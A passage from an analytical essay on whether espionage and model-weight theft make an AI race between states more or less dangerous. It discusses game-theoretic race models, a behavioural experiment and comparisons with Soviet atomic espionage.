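These numbers are invented, and the model exaggerates the effect. It assumes that the higher score always wins, and that the leader gives up safety whenever that is needed to stay ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows for luck. When both sides pause, its formula for the leader's chance of winning is:

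chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−lead ÷ uncertainty))

If the lead equals the uncertainty, the leader has a 73% chance of winning, and a theft that cuts the lead by two thirds reduces this to 58%. If the uncertainty is twice the lead, the same theft reduces the leader's chance only from 62% to 54%, so the leader has less reason to panic about it.

The direction of the effect is still plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

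Spying also tells each side more about the other, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this can make a race more dangerous. Their formulas give the following results for two teams at maximum enmity, with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's capability | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

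Teams have the most reason to cut corners when they know they are close, but they may relax if they learn they are far apart. More information therefore does not increase the danger in every version of the model.

Discovering spies can also increase enmity. Nunn May's exposure in 1946 came while governments were discussing international control of atomic energy, and it probably made agreement harder. In *AI 2027*, the American president responds to the theft of model weights with cyberattacks. The race model leaves out sabotage and war, which could be more dangerous than either side's lack of caution.

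### When a closer race is safer

Stafford and colleagues found that a theft could sometimes make a race safer. In their model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. At each step, a state can deploy it or wait to learn more. Deploying a more powerful version makes a state more likely to win, but also makes a disaster that hurts both states more likely.

If the state that is behind is very weak, it has too little chance of winning to cut corners and risk a disaster. If the states are only moderately hostile, it does not mind losing enough to take that risk. In either case, helping it catch up makes the race more dangerous. But if the states are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, cutting corners is its best chance of winning. Helping it catch up then lowers the risk, because it can hope to win without cutting corners. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running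 race, where runners who are level near the finish have less reason to cheat than someone slightly behind, and those far behind give up.

China has good models of its own and lags by six or seven months, so it looks more like a capable competitor slightly behind. If China were hostile enough, this would be an argument that stealing a model might calm the race.

However, the model assumes that a state gets a more powerful technology by learning about it, and that this knowledge also makes deployment safer. A state that steals weights gets the power without the knowledge. In the model, using a technology at the limit of one's knowledge is dangerous, and a thief could go beyond that limit. The result is therefore a poor reason to be relaxed about theft.

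In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people in a game in which a safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves increased the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe move more often, and those who were ahead less often.

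If states behaved like this, a theft would make the thief more careful and the victim less so. But the effect of position was statistically weak, and it came from an exploratory analysis after the researchers' planned hypotheses had failed. A clearer effect was that players were more likely to play unsafe when their opponent had just done so. Also, neither player in the game could cause a disaster for both.

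Theft could make it harder for rivals to agree to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their progress, because a firm that breaks the agreement can build a larger lead before anyone responds. A state that secretly stole weights would have the same opportunity. Spies could also support such an agreement by revealing whether the other side was keeping it, but they could do that without stealing the weights.

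### Whether the comparison is worth making

Some people think comparing AI with nuclear weapons does more harm than good. The bomb had one purpose and an immediate effect, while AI is useful for almost everything and may spread slowly. The Modern War Institute essay cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that technologies such as electricity take years or decades to change an economy, and that a country's ability to absorb them often matters more than who invented them. No government ran a Manhattan Project for electricity, although all modern weapons factories depend on it. If AI is similar, a stolen model would be of little use to a country whose companies didn't know how to apply it.

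Critics also worry that the comparison encourages a race. The scientists who urged the United States to build the bomb feared a German one, but Germany had decided against a large programme by the summer of 1942. In the late 1950s American officials expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, but in 1961 they learned that it had four. Someone who starts from nuclear history may assume, without checking, that China is racing to build superhuman AI and will do anything to steal it.

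These are good reasons not to borrow numbers or policies from the 1940s. The one to three years that espionage saved on the Soviet bomb cannot be used to estimate how many months a stolen model would save. The Manhattan Project's successes also do not show that the United States should start another one.

But the Soviet case is still useful for studying the narrower question of which tasks theft shortens. The Soviet Union stole its rival's most valuable technology and still had to do most of the work, and the case is documented well enough for historians to see where the stolen papers saved time and where they did not. Although AI models differ from bombs, analysts can ask the same question about an AI company that has the weights but lacks chips or experienced researchers.

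The comparison with electricity also has a weakness, because a model, unlike a national power grid, can be copied onto a portable drive. A country may need decades to rebuild its economy around AI, but a thief could use a stolen model for hacking right away.

A rival's progress in AI would also be harder to detect than Soviet progress on the bomb was in 1949. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test within days, and even then some officials did not want to believe the test had happened. According to the Modern War Institute essay, no such physical evidence will show that a country has crossed a threshold in AI.
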